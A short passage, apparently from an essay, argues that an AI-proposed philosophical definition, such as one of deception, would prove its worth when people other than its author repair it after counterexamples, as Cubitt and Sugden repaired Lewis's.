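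That would still be evidence from mathematics. In philosophy, the evidence would come from how people respond to an objection. Suppose an AI system proposes a definition of deception and someone finds a counterexample like the crime boss and the undercover agent. If people who had no part in the proposal then repair the definition, as Cubitt and Sugden repaired Lewis's, it has advocates and no longer needs its author. If critics instead move on to the next of a hundred proposals, the lack of an author who cares about the definition will have mattered a great deal. People seem more likely to repair a definition that has already explained something they were puzzled about than one proposed on its own.
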